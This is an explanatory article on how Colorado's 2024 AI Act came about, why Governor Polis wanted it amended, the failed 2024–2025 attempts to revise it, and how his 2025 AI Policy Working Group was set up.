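# How Governor Polis's Colorado AI Policy Working Group was formed and reached consensus

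## The 2024 Colorado AI law and why its own governor wanted it changed

Governor Jared Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Working Group in October 2025 to settle a dispute over Senate Bill 24-205, usually known as the Colorado AI Act. The act set rules for companies whose AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Polis signed it in May 2024 but told legislators in writing that he wanted it changed. The group, made up of business, technology, consumer and civil rights representatives, met in private with a professional facilitator. On March 17, 2026, it announced unanimous agreement on a draft framework to replace the act. Legislators based a new bill, SB 26-189, largely on that draft, and Polis signed it soon after the 2026 session ended, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The 2024 act never took effect.

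Three elected officials were involved throughout. Polis, a Democrat, became known as an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s. Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat from Denver and the majority leader of the state senate, wrote the 2024 act and sponsored its replacement. Phil Weiser, the attorney general, was to write the act's detailed rules and would have been the only person able to enforce it.

### What the act covered

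Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys software to screen job applicants. The software scores each résumé, and a recruiter invites the twenty highest scorers to an interview. This use is typical of what the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to regulate, and it makes the law's main terms easier to explain.

The software vendor is the developer, a person doing business in Colorado who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. The company that bought the software is the deployer, a person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk system. One firm can be both. If the Denver company deliberately altered the software in a way that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would take on a developer's duties in addition to its duties as a deployer. The applicants are "consumers", which the act defines as any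 Colorado resident.

The act defined a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or on its cost or terms. It covered eight fields: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Rejecting a job applicant clearly qualified. In *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw thought "employment opportunity" might also cover performance management, discipline and even workplace surveillance.

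The law covered the Denver company even if a human recruiter made the final choice. A system counted as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, which meant any AI output that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. A résumé score that determines who gets an interview does both. The definition excluded software for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded many everyday tools, such as spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

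The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impact, it could cover harm that nobody at the vendor or the Denver company intended. For example, the vendor might train its software on the résumés of people its customers hired in the past, and the software might then give lower scores to applicants over fifty. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

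### What companies had to do

Both firms owed applicants "reasonable care" to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The term comes from negligence law, where a company breaks its duty if it fails to take the precautions a sensible company would have taken, not merely because something went wrong.

Most of the vendor's other duties were to disclose information. It had to give the Denver company a summary of the data behind the software, the software's known limits and harmful uses, a description of how it had tested for discrimination, and anything else the company needed for an impact assessment. It also had to post a public statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination. If it learned from its own testing or a credible customer report that the software had caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every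 customer it knew of.

The Denver company's list was longer:

- It had to run a risk management program, reasonable for its size and measured against a recognized standard such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.
- It had to complete an impact assessment, a written study of the software's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. It owed a new one every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification, and had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the software.
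- It had to review the software every year to make sure that it was not causing discrimination.
- Before any decision, it had to tell applicants that it was using the software, and for what.
- It owed each rejected applicant the principal reasons, including how far the software had contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and could appeal, with a human reviewing the case if that was technically feasible.
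- It had to describe on its website the high-risk systems it used and the way it managed their risks.
- If it discovered that the software had discriminated, it had ninety days to report this to the attorney general.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the software on its own data, kept to the uses the vendor had disclosed and passed on the vendor's assessment to consumers. It still had to provide notices, explanations and appeals, and it still owed the duty of care. Insurers and banks already under comparable rules counted as compliant. A separate provision required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not, unless this was obvious.

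Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue the Denver company for breaking it, though she kept any claims she had under other laws, including those against discrimination. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000 each, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. A company that had met the act's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing and followed a recognized risk framework.

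### Polis signs "with reservations"

The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and that it cleared its last vote four weeks later, on May 8, the final day of the session. It passed 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Polis's administration had wanted a task force to study the issue instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. People at the Capitol talked of a veto, but Polis told reporters that month that the distant effective date left "ample time" for improvements, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He signed the bill on May 17.

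When Polis signed the act, he sent legislators a letter objecting to the burden of its "complex compliance regime". He also argued that a patchwork of state AI laws would hold back innovation and competition, and he asked Congress for a national law that would override them, including Colorado's. His most basic objection was to the act's definition of discrimination. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes the passage, in which he wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine that idea before the act took effect.

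This description of American law is too simple, at least for hiring, where disparate impact doctrine has long covered some practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. The act's definition also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which ties it to what other law already forbids. Polis had a stronger case against the act's compliance requirements. Ordinary discrimination law makes the Denver company answer for a biased result once someone complains, but under the act it would have had to write assessments, send notices and run a risk program even if its software had never treated anyone unfairly.

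Polis said the guardrails, limitations and long timeline in the final version were adequate for him to sign it. He wanted industry and other interested parties to use the intervening time to fine-tune it. JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* quotes his request that legislators send a later bill "for my signature" to amend the act. A critic of the act at the R Street Institute remarked in *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* that the statement read more like a veto notice.

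Technology companies shared most of his worries and added some practical ones. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, told Polis that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover all software. It also objected to the appeals, arguing that because rejected applicants have no way of knowing whether discrimination played a part, they would appeal any decision they disliked. If 600 Coloradans apply to the Denver company and twenty get interviews, the company must give 580 explanations and could face as many appeals. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver firm Thumper.ai, worried that a bank might feed loan applications into his general-purpose language model and then blame him for the outcome.

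Consumer advocates also wanted changes, but to make the law stricter. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak, the small-business exemption was far too broad and the protection for trade secrets was open to abuse. He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for. Weiser's office had also testified that it feared the bill had too few guardrails.

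### Rodriguez's case for the law

Before turning to AI, Rodriguez sponsored Colorado's 2021 consumer privacy act, the third such state law in the country. He then joined a bipartisan group of legislators from many states who met to learn about AI and agree on common definitions. He and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, drafted matching bills that other states could copy, hoping to head off complaints about a patchwork of state laws. The plan failed when Connecticut's governor threatened to veto Maroney's bill, but Rodriguez went ahead alone. On May 3, 2024, he told the Senate that this was "scary policy because we are in scary times with technology", and that the bill was already much narrower than the one he had started with.

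He gave a fuller defense in *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), an episode of the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's podcast Regulatory Oversight, released in January 2026. By then he had been under attack for the act for more than a year and a half, and his account may be tidier than his thinking in 2024. He described the act as essentially a disclosure and transparency bill with some risk assessments and a duty to do no harm. He said everyone knows that these systems will make errors, and the act gave a defense to companies that looked for errors and fixed them, rather than punishing every error. It also did not allow private lawsuits. He struggled to understand the resistance because "it's really asking them to try". He said more liability could come later, as the technology matured, and he thought of the act as a chassis on which the state could build more specific laws for employment,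 finance and other industries.

The act's text supports Rodriguez on liability. It required only reasonable care, a modest standard, and a company that did its paperwork would start any case with a presumption that it had met that standard. But the critics objected to the paperwork itself, which they saw as the expensive part of complying. Rodriguez conceded some of this. He said he had consulted the technology industry at length but had probably not done the work that small startups needed, and that a small family business would not have the capacity for large numbers of risk assessments. He also recalled a member of a later task force who put photographs of medical equipment on a website, and whose lawyer had advised that the act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought the lawyer was wrong, but a law that leaves a business owner paying for that advice is not clear enough,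 and he accepted that its scope needed fine-tuning.

In a press release of June 4, 2024, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), Weiser praised the act as a new standard for governing AI. Nine days later he, Polis and Rodriguez signed an open letter from the State of Colorado (2024) that promised to revise it. Among other changes, they proposed shifting from disclosure in advance toward investigation by the attorney general after the fact, which would have removed much of what Rodriguez regarded as the core of his bill. Within a month of the act's signing, Rodriguez, its author, had publicly agreed that it should change, though how much remained open.

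### A law that would take effect unless someone changed it

The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. In August 2025, after attempts to rewrite the act had failed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date to June 30, 2026 without changing the duties. Rodriguez said he wanted to give legislators one more session to work something out.

This arrangement shaped the bargaining because the law had already passed, so its opponents could not win by blocking a bill, as opponents usually can. If the talks collapsed, the Denver company would need to have its risk program, notices and appeals ready by the end of June. Some deployers said they could not manage it. Roger Gose, technology director of the Garfield County school district and later a member of the working group, said that small and medium-sized districts had neither the money nor the staff to comply,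 according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*. To get relief, the business side needed a majority in both chambers before the session ended in May.

Without a deal, the act would stand, which favored its supporters, but they could not count on that outcome. The act's effective date had already been delayed once and could be delayed again, and Polis, who had asked for an amending bill, was unlikely to veto one that cut the act back. The act also fell short of what some supporters wanted, since it gave individuals no right to sue and left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. They eventually gave up much of it. The 2026 law has no duty of care, risk management programs or impact assessments, as Duball notes in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

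## Three attempts at agreement that failed in 2024 and 2025

Between August 2024 and August 2025, Robert Rodriguez led three attempts to negotiate changes to the Colorado AI Act. He chaired a public task force, then wrote a bill to amend it at the end of the 2025 regular session and another for a special session that August. All three failed, and the legislature changed nothing in the act except its effective date.

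### The 2024 task force

The legislature created the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force to study the act and recommend changes. In an open letter in June 2024, Polis, Phil Weiser and Rodriguez described the task force as already established and promised to hold their own talks alongside it. Some later accounts trace the task force to that letter, and Goodland (2025), in *5 takeaways from Colorados 2025 special session*, writes that the three men asked for one. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group*, they wanted a definition of AI closer to the federal one, duties aimed more at developers than at small businesses using bought software, and appeals that went to the attorney general. Under that plan, the vendor of the résumé software would have had most of the duties, and a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination would have complained to Weiser's office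 instead of the Denver company.

The task force had 26 members, including four legislators. Rodriguez was chair, and Representative Brianna Titone, a Democrat from Arvada, was vice chair. The other two legislators were Republicans, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. The industry members included Loren Furman, who runs the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association; and Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a national trade group. The consumer, civil rights and labor members included Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation.

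The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force met six times between August 29, 2024, and January 31, 2025, and put its presentations, meeting summaries and draft recommendations online, according to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025). The Colorado General Assembly posted the technology associations' combined proposals and the public interest groups' marked-up copy of the act with the December materials, so anyone could compare them. But the schedule left little time for bargaining. The first meeting dealt with procedure. The next four went to presentations from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and from advocates, academics and state agencies. Only the last meeting was about the recommendations. Furman said a year later that she had suggested hiring a professional facilitator.

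In its February 2025 report, the task force sorted the suggested changes by how close its members were to agreeing on them. It did not propose wording for a new law.

| State of agreement | Examples in the report |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | A handful of minor changes, none of them named |
| Consensus that a problem exists, but not on the details of a fix | Which decisions count as consequential; the lists of exemptions; what developers must tell deployers; when an impact assessment is due |
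| Agreement possible only as part of a wider trade | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; the meaning of "intentional and substantial modification"; reports to the attorney general; the risk management program |
| Firm disagreement | The meaning of "substantial factor"; the duty of care; the small-business exemption; a right to cure, meaning time to fix a violation before the attorney general acts; trade secrets; appeals; the attorney general's rulemaking and perhaps the starting date |

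The Gazette summed this up as more disagreement than agreement. The members were more hopeful, and wrote that compromise was achievable on many issues. Of the fifteen examples they listed, seven fell under firm disagreement, and the four that needed a wider trade were hardly closer to a settlement. If the Denver company no longer had to report discrimination to the attorney general, for example, the explanations it gave to rejected applicants would matter more, and advocates would want to settle those first. The definition of discrimination likewise depended on the duty of care, meaning what companies had to do to prevent discrimination, which was one of the items on which the members were furthest apart. They made no substantive recommendations on those items and asked everyone to keep talking.

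The list had no separate entry on how a developer and a deployer should share liability for the same act of discrimination. Six months later, the most promising of the three deals failed over that question.

### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the regular session ended. In it, he gave up much of his own act. The bill removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. According to Colorado Capitol Watch, it also addressed Polis's main complaint by redefining algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that violates existing anti-discrimination law, and it exempted developers who publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) adds that the bill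 would have delayed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and raised the small-business threshold from 50 workers to 100.

The bill's only public hearing, on May 5, lasted less than an hour. Nine witnesses testified and none supported it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Five opposed it, four for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. Even Forseth, speaking for organized labor, was neutral. She complained that industry had received 90 percent of what it wanted and had still refused, because technology companies could not agree on how the state should regulate them.

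Some critics objected to the bill's substance. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association said the bill exempted anti-fraud systems but removed most of that exemption by widening the definition of a consequential decision, so a bank might have to notify a customer each time it blocked a suspicious card payment. Others objected to its timing. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a former member of the task force, called the bill "a last-minute, poorly executed patch". Venture capitalists, public schools and colleges also criticized it. When Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill at least improved on the act, she answered that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing it.

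Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the bill inadequate and asked for a one-year delay if the legislature could not fix it in the days remaining. He wanted to exempt deployers from impact assessments. They might still have to disclose that they used AI, but vendors would assess the risks, except for young startups with little capital and revenue. He also worried that policing the paperwork of every business, school and hospital that used such software would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

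Rodriguez brought an amendment to the hearing that would have moved the starting date from February 1 to April 14, 2026. Saunders wanted it moved to the end of that year. After she testified, Rodriguez asked the committee to postpone his own bill indefinitely. It voted 5 to 2 to do so, which killed the bill. The Gazette reports that the bill died on the last day of the session, but the committee record dates the vote to May 5, two days earlier.

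Later that Monday, Polis and Weiser sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the act until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, Senator Michael Bennet, and Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. Rodriguez, who had signed the June 2024 letter, did not. A last attempt to pass a delay failed before adjournment. In *Colorado’s AI Act*, Simon attributes that failure to a filibuster by Titone.

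The shortage of time only partly explains the failure. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model once it was in use. That fits Forseth's complaint. "Industry" included both the vendor and the Denver company, and each had reason to prefer a law that put the work on the other. Rodriguez doubted that a later date would have helped. He told KUNC (2025) that the problem was reaching any balance between business and consumers, and promised to reconvene the parties within weeks.

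### The special session of August 2025

Polis called legislators back to Denver on August 21, mainly to deal with a budget gap of about $750 million, and also put the AI act on the agenda. Rodriguez thought this was a mistake and said he would rather have spent the summer preparing for the 2026 session. There was no deal on AI when the session began. Goodland contrasts the result with a 2024 special session on property taxes, which went smoothly because the governor, legislators and two key groups had agreed on a deal beforehand.

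Legislators introduced four bills. Baisley's would have repealed the act and relied on existing consumer protections, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). A second, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), would have limited the act to decisions about employment and public safety. Both were Republican bills and failed on the first day. The main contest was between the other two, both from the Democratic majority, as Axios had predicted in *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025).

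Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, both Democrats, sponsored House Bill 25B-1008 with bipartisan support. It would have let the attorney general pursue AI companies under the state's existing consumer protection law and required chatbots to disclose that they were not human. A House committee approved it 8 to 5 on August 21, and TechNet's director called it a step in the right direction, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025). EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the bill only restated existing law and did not replace the rights it removed. The sponsors later reduced it to a delay until October 2026, which technology companies and schools supported, and it became the fallback in case talks on the other bill collapsed.

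The other bill was Rodriguez's SB 25B-004. The version published after the first committee hearing would have replaced the 2024 act with a shorter "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", which had no duty of care, risk management program or appeal. Before scoring an application, the Denver company would have had to tell the applicant which vendor's software it was using, including the version number. Within thirty days it would have had to list the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the score, and the applicant could have corrected any errors. The vendor would have had to give the Denver company an analysis of how the software might violate consumer protection or anti-discrimination law. This would have moved much of the work of assessing risk to developers, as Weiser had wanted.

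In exchange, the bill made both companies jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the software facilitated, so either could have to pay all the damages. The vendor could escape liability only through a safe harbor, which required it to show that the Denver company had misused the software, that the vendor had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it had either been unable to foresee the misuse or had expressly forbidden it. Like the 2024 act, the bill gave applicants no right of their own to sue.

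This trade won over the consumer side. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025), 26 witnesses supported the bill at its first hearing, including representatives of AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO. Fourteen asked for amendments, including representatives of the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, the state's school executives, and Polis's agencies for information technology and economic development. Three opposed it outright, from the technology trade group NetChoice, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance and the Colorado Independent AI Coalition. The committee passed it 4 to 3.

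More than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records that Simon quotes. Simon treats them all as industry lobbyists, but the analysis counted organizations of every kind. It found that Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives had each hired several lobbyists. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora also pressed for a pause, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

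The bill was then stuck in the Senate Appropriations Committee for three days. The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez changed the committee's membership to get it out on Sunday, August 24. The Democratic majority grew from 4-3 to 5-2, and another senator replaced Jeff Bridges, a Democrat who seemed to oppose the bill. The committee passed the bill by one vote, with Judy Amabile, a Boulder Democrat and a sponsor of the rival bill, voting against it. Rodriguez also made concessions, moving the starting date to May 2026 and, by Simon's account, dropping the list of twenty characteristics. That night leading Democrats told their colleagues they had the framework of a deal.

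### Who had agreed to the deal

By Monday morning it was falling apart. The immediate cause was an amendment Rodriguez offered late on Sunday, which removed the safe harbor. Joint and several liability had been in the bill from the start, although TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* describes the amendment as creating it. Without the safe harbor, the résumé vendor could have had to pay for discrimination even when the Denver company had used the software in a way the vendor had forbidden. Technology leaders warned that developers would leave Colorado, since no other state had such a rule. Simon writes that Rodriguez offered to withdraw the amendment, but too late.

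Rodriguez's account of the talks' progress changed within a day. On Sunday he told The Colorado Sun, "There's no deal yet." On Monday he told the Senate, "My coalition reached a deal less than 24 hours ago," and blamed the technology industry for undoing it in a few hours, according to *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (Brumer and Wilson, 2025). He said the coalition consisted of consumer protection organizations, educators, labor and business.

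EPIC wrote that the bill came out of negotiations between public interest and labor groups on one side and schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses on the other. The "business" side was therefore mostly deployers, who stood to gain from a law that moved duties and liability toward developers. At Thursday's hearing the bankers had been neutral and the school executives had wanted amendments, so if they accepted the deal, they probably did so over the weekend. The Colorado Sun reported that "some in the tech industry" had also agreed, but did not name them.

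The largest technology companies had not agreed. Their representatives complained on Sunday night that the negotiators had left them out, while the parts of the deal that affected them were still unsettled. The Colorado Chamber had not agreed either. In Daily Camera's *Colorado lawmakers hit a familiar wall*, Furman and others say there was never a deal because they had not accepted it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said afterward that the proposal "fell short", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

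The legislators announced an agreement among the bill's supporters and some deployers before the companies facing the new liability had accepted it. Titone blamed those companies, saying that "we had a good thing going" and that they did not want to compromise or accept any liability. The companies had many lobbyists in the building and three days to object, but they had never agreed to the deal. Rodriguez could not pass the bill without their consent, because enough Senate Democrats shared their doubts to defeat it.

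The opponents also had a better alternative to compromise than the law's supporters may have expected. Technology companies preferred the 2024 act to a compromise with joint liability and no safe harbor, especially if the legislature would postpone the act. Rodriguez noted this with some bitterness, but his own final amendment had contributed to it by making the compromise riskier for developers than the law it was supposed to improve.

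### The delay

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced the entire text of SB 25B-004 with a change of date to June 30, 2026, which was later than the May date he had offered and earlier than the October date in the rival bill. The House passed it 48 to 14 on Tuesday. TSS Colorado reports the Senate vote as 32 to 2, while The Colorado Sun (2025) and other outlets report 29 to 3. These are probably different votes, since the Senate first passed the bill on Monday and had to vote again after the House amended it. Titone took her name off the bill and urged her colleagues to reject it. Polis signed it on August 28.

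Simon argues that this was no victory for the technology industry, which had spent heavily without changing any of the act's duties. He is right about the text, but the industry had wanted more time since the spring, and it got another regular session to seek a lighter law. Both sides had also shifted their positions during the talks. Bridges said that he had seen more progress in two and a half days than in the previous two and a half years, and Titone, though angry, said that they had come closer to a deal than ever before, according to a Colorado Newsline article that Alamosa Citizen republished.

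### Disputes still open in September 2025

Because nothing except the date had become law, every firm disagreement from the task force's report remained open, and the 2025 talks had added the question of shared liability. Furman said that October that enforcement was still the central sticking point. The list looked like this:

- **Liability:** whether a developer should pay for discrimination by a customer using its system, and whether it should have a safe harbor for misuse.
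- **The duty of care:** whether to keep it. Both of Rodriguez's 2025 bills had dropped it.
- **Right to cure:** whether a company should get time to fix a violation before the attorney general could act.
- **Impact assessments:** who should write them, and how often. Weiser wanted to spare deployers.
- **Scope:** how much an AI system had to contribute to a decision before the law applied, which turned on the words "substantial factor".
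- **Appeals:** whether a rejected applicant should get a human review. Stauss expected advocates to give this up, and the Sunshine Act had left it out.
- **Small businesses:** whether to keep the exemption at 50 employees, widen it or narrow it.
- **Trade secrets:** how much companies could withhold.
- **Rules and timing:** how far the attorney general's rulemaking should reach, and whether June 30 left enough time to comply.

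## How the working group was set up and who sat on it

### The Chamber of Commerce's proposal

The idea for the group came from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, one of the parties to the dispute. In August 2025, the month of the special session, the Chamber asked for another working group led by a mediator, and Polis adopted a similar format, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations*. Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* reports more directly that he convened the group on the Chamber's recommendation.

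The Chamber's complaints about the special session suggest why it wanted a mediator. Dollar (2025) wrote in *Special Session Recap*, a post on the Chamber's blog, that the Chamber was still sending offers to Robert Rodriguez when consumer groups, unions and the House sponsors of his bill claimed a broad agreement. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) said in a statement at the time that it had worked in good faith for a compromise, and it criticized "a rushed special session process". A fixed membership and a neutral person running the meetings would make it harder for some of the parties to announce a deal that the others had not accepted.

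### Polis's letter of October 13

Two weeks before Polis formed the group, a questioner at an AI conference in Denver complained to him that the act's duty of reasonable care was too vague for companies to follow. Polis said he preferred a national law but thought one was three or four years away. In the meantime, he wanted a new state law that would let companies reach Colorado consumers at lower cost and with "greater predictability", The Colorado Sun reported.

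Polis convened the group with a letter dated October 13, 2025. He asked members to favor solutions that were based on evidence, reduced bias, left little ambiguity and helped both innovation and the economy. The solutions also had to fit national standards and best practices, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law*. Polis wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone" and told members to study other states' laws, including California's, for ways to protect consumers and promote innovation.

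The Gazette read that line as a reference to his view that Congress should act. The line also pushed the group toward a lighter law. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* notes that the 2024 act was the most comprehensive AI regulation in the country. Staying close to what other states had done would therefore mean dropping some of the act's duties. Polis listed bias first among his aims, but he also listed ambiguity, innovation and national alignment, all subjects on which companies had attacked the act.

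He wrote that enforcement would "undoubtedly be a major consideration" and asked members to weigh it "in the context of the other obligations placed on developers and deployers". Enforcement and obligations depend on each other. If the law required the Denver company only to tell job applicants that it was using the résumé software, the company might accept quick fines for failing to. If it also had to write impact assessments and run a risk program, it would have many more ways to make a mistake and press harder for time to fix one.

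The group could only recommend a draft, which legislators would still have to turn into a bill and pass before the 2024 act took effect on June 30, 2026. Its first meeting, on Thursday, October 16, was for organizational matters. Loren Furman, the Chamber's president and chief executive, called the schedule "aggressive" and said that if the group failed, she would support another delay. If she could get one, failure would do businesses little harm, but consumers would wait even longer for any protection.

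### No legislators and no lobbyists

Four legislators had served on the 2024 task force, with Rodriguez as chair, but none served on the new group. Polis said that "without elected officials in the room", he was asking "those who know this issue best" to help write a framework. He also praised the good-faith negotiations of the special session and said the group could build on them.

Representative Brianna Titone, the task force's former vice chair, wrote that no legislators took part in the working group and that this was "by design because of open meeting laws", in an email quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*.

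Colorado's open meetings law requires a "state public body" to admit the public whenever two or more of its members meet to discuss public business. According to guidance from the Colorado Department of Education, a task force created by the legislature counts as such a body. Polis created his group by letter and kept legislators off it, which gave him a better argument that it could meet in private.

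That argument was open to challenge, because the law's definition also covers "advisory" bodies. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawsuit* describes a case about a different group, a 15-member working group of the state's Energy and Carbon Management Commission. The commissioners refused to open its meetings, saying it was not a state public body, and a man they had turned away sued, arguing that the law covers advisory boards. Someone could make the same argument about a group that a governor appoints to recommend legislation, even if no legislator belongs to it.

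The arrangement also kept out Rodriguez, the act's author. Coltrain and Klamann reported in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that Rodriguez had not yet reviewed the draft on the day the group released it.

Polis's October statement explained why the group had no elected officials but did not mention lobbyists. They were probably left out because of the heavy lobbying during the special session. Organizations that lobby were still represented, however. By Dollar's account, the Chamber led the coalition that got Rodriguez's bill reduced to a delay. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) describes Furman as representing industry in the working group's negotiations. Working group member Marissa Molina is chief policy and communications officer of the Community Economic Defense Project, a nonprofit that helps Coloradans facing eviction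 and other financial trouble.

Five of the six people whom news reports name as members testified for their organizations at the replacement bill's first Senate hearing on May 5, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Testifying does not by itself make someone a lobbyist, but it does show that these members speak to legislators on behalf of an interest. The restriction seems to have excluded professional lobbyists while admitting the executives and policy staff of groups that try to influence legislation.

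This may have affected some organizations more than others. The Chamber's president had served on the 2024 task force and could return. Kjersten Forseth, the Colorado AFL-CIO's member, was a lobbyist and presumably could not. A large technology company would probably have had the same difficulty, because its employees who follow state bills usually work in government affairs, but a trade association could still represent it.

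### Size, blocs and selection

Furman told The Gazette that she was more optimistic about this group than about the task force, partly because of its design. The group was smaller than the 26-member task force, but reports from the week of its first meeting differ on its exact size. The Denver Post reported 18 members, while The Gazette reported 19 voting members and two non-voting members. Polis may have added someone late, or one newspaper may have miscounted.

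The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Titone later referred to the group's "voting members", which fits The Gazette's account that some members had no vote. News reports do not identify the two nonvoting members. They could have been state officials, since the 2024 task force included the attorney general's office and the state's information technology office, but this is only a guess.

The Denver Post divided the members into three blocs: developers of AI, agencies and companies that use it (deployers), and labor and advocacy groups that had generally wanted tighter oversight. This suited the dispute better than a division between business and consumers, because developers and deployers had been at odds in both of the 2025 attempts. With separate blocs, the résumé vendor and the Denver company would each have members who shared its interests. Even so, TSS Colorado reports that business and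 technology groups were often on one side, with civil rights and labor groups on the other.

Polis also had far more control over the membership than he had in 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which created the task force, described all 26 seats and divided the power to fill them. The governor appointed six members, the president of the Senate and the speaker of the House seven each, and the minority leaders of the two chambers two each. The attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or people they designated, held the last two seats.

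The bill reserved some of those seats for interests that might otherwise have gone unrepresented: one each for a coalition of labor organizations, a civil liberties organization, a disability organization and an organization for people who had historically experienced algorithmic discrimination. Another was for an expert in measuring bias and misuse in AI systems. The bill also directed the appointing officials to include people from outside the Front Range, the urban corridor that contains Denver, and, as far as practicable, people with disabilities. No statute required Polis to consider any of this when he chose his group, though he may have done so.

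Polis could also have tried to revive the existing task force. House Bill 24-1468 allowed it to keep meeting after its report and scheduled its repeal for September 2027. Creating a new group avoided three constraints: Polis had appointed only a few of the task force's members, Rodriguez had been its chair, and the bill required it to post summaries of its meetings and drafts of its recommendations online.

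### The facilitator

The Gazette reported in October that the group would "employ a professional facilitator", but did not name one or say who would pay. The record of the May 2026 hearing identifies the facilitator as Berrick Abramson and lists his testimony on the bill as neutral. Abramson is president of Confluence Policy & Strategy Group, a Denver firm that designs and leads negotiations over public policy.

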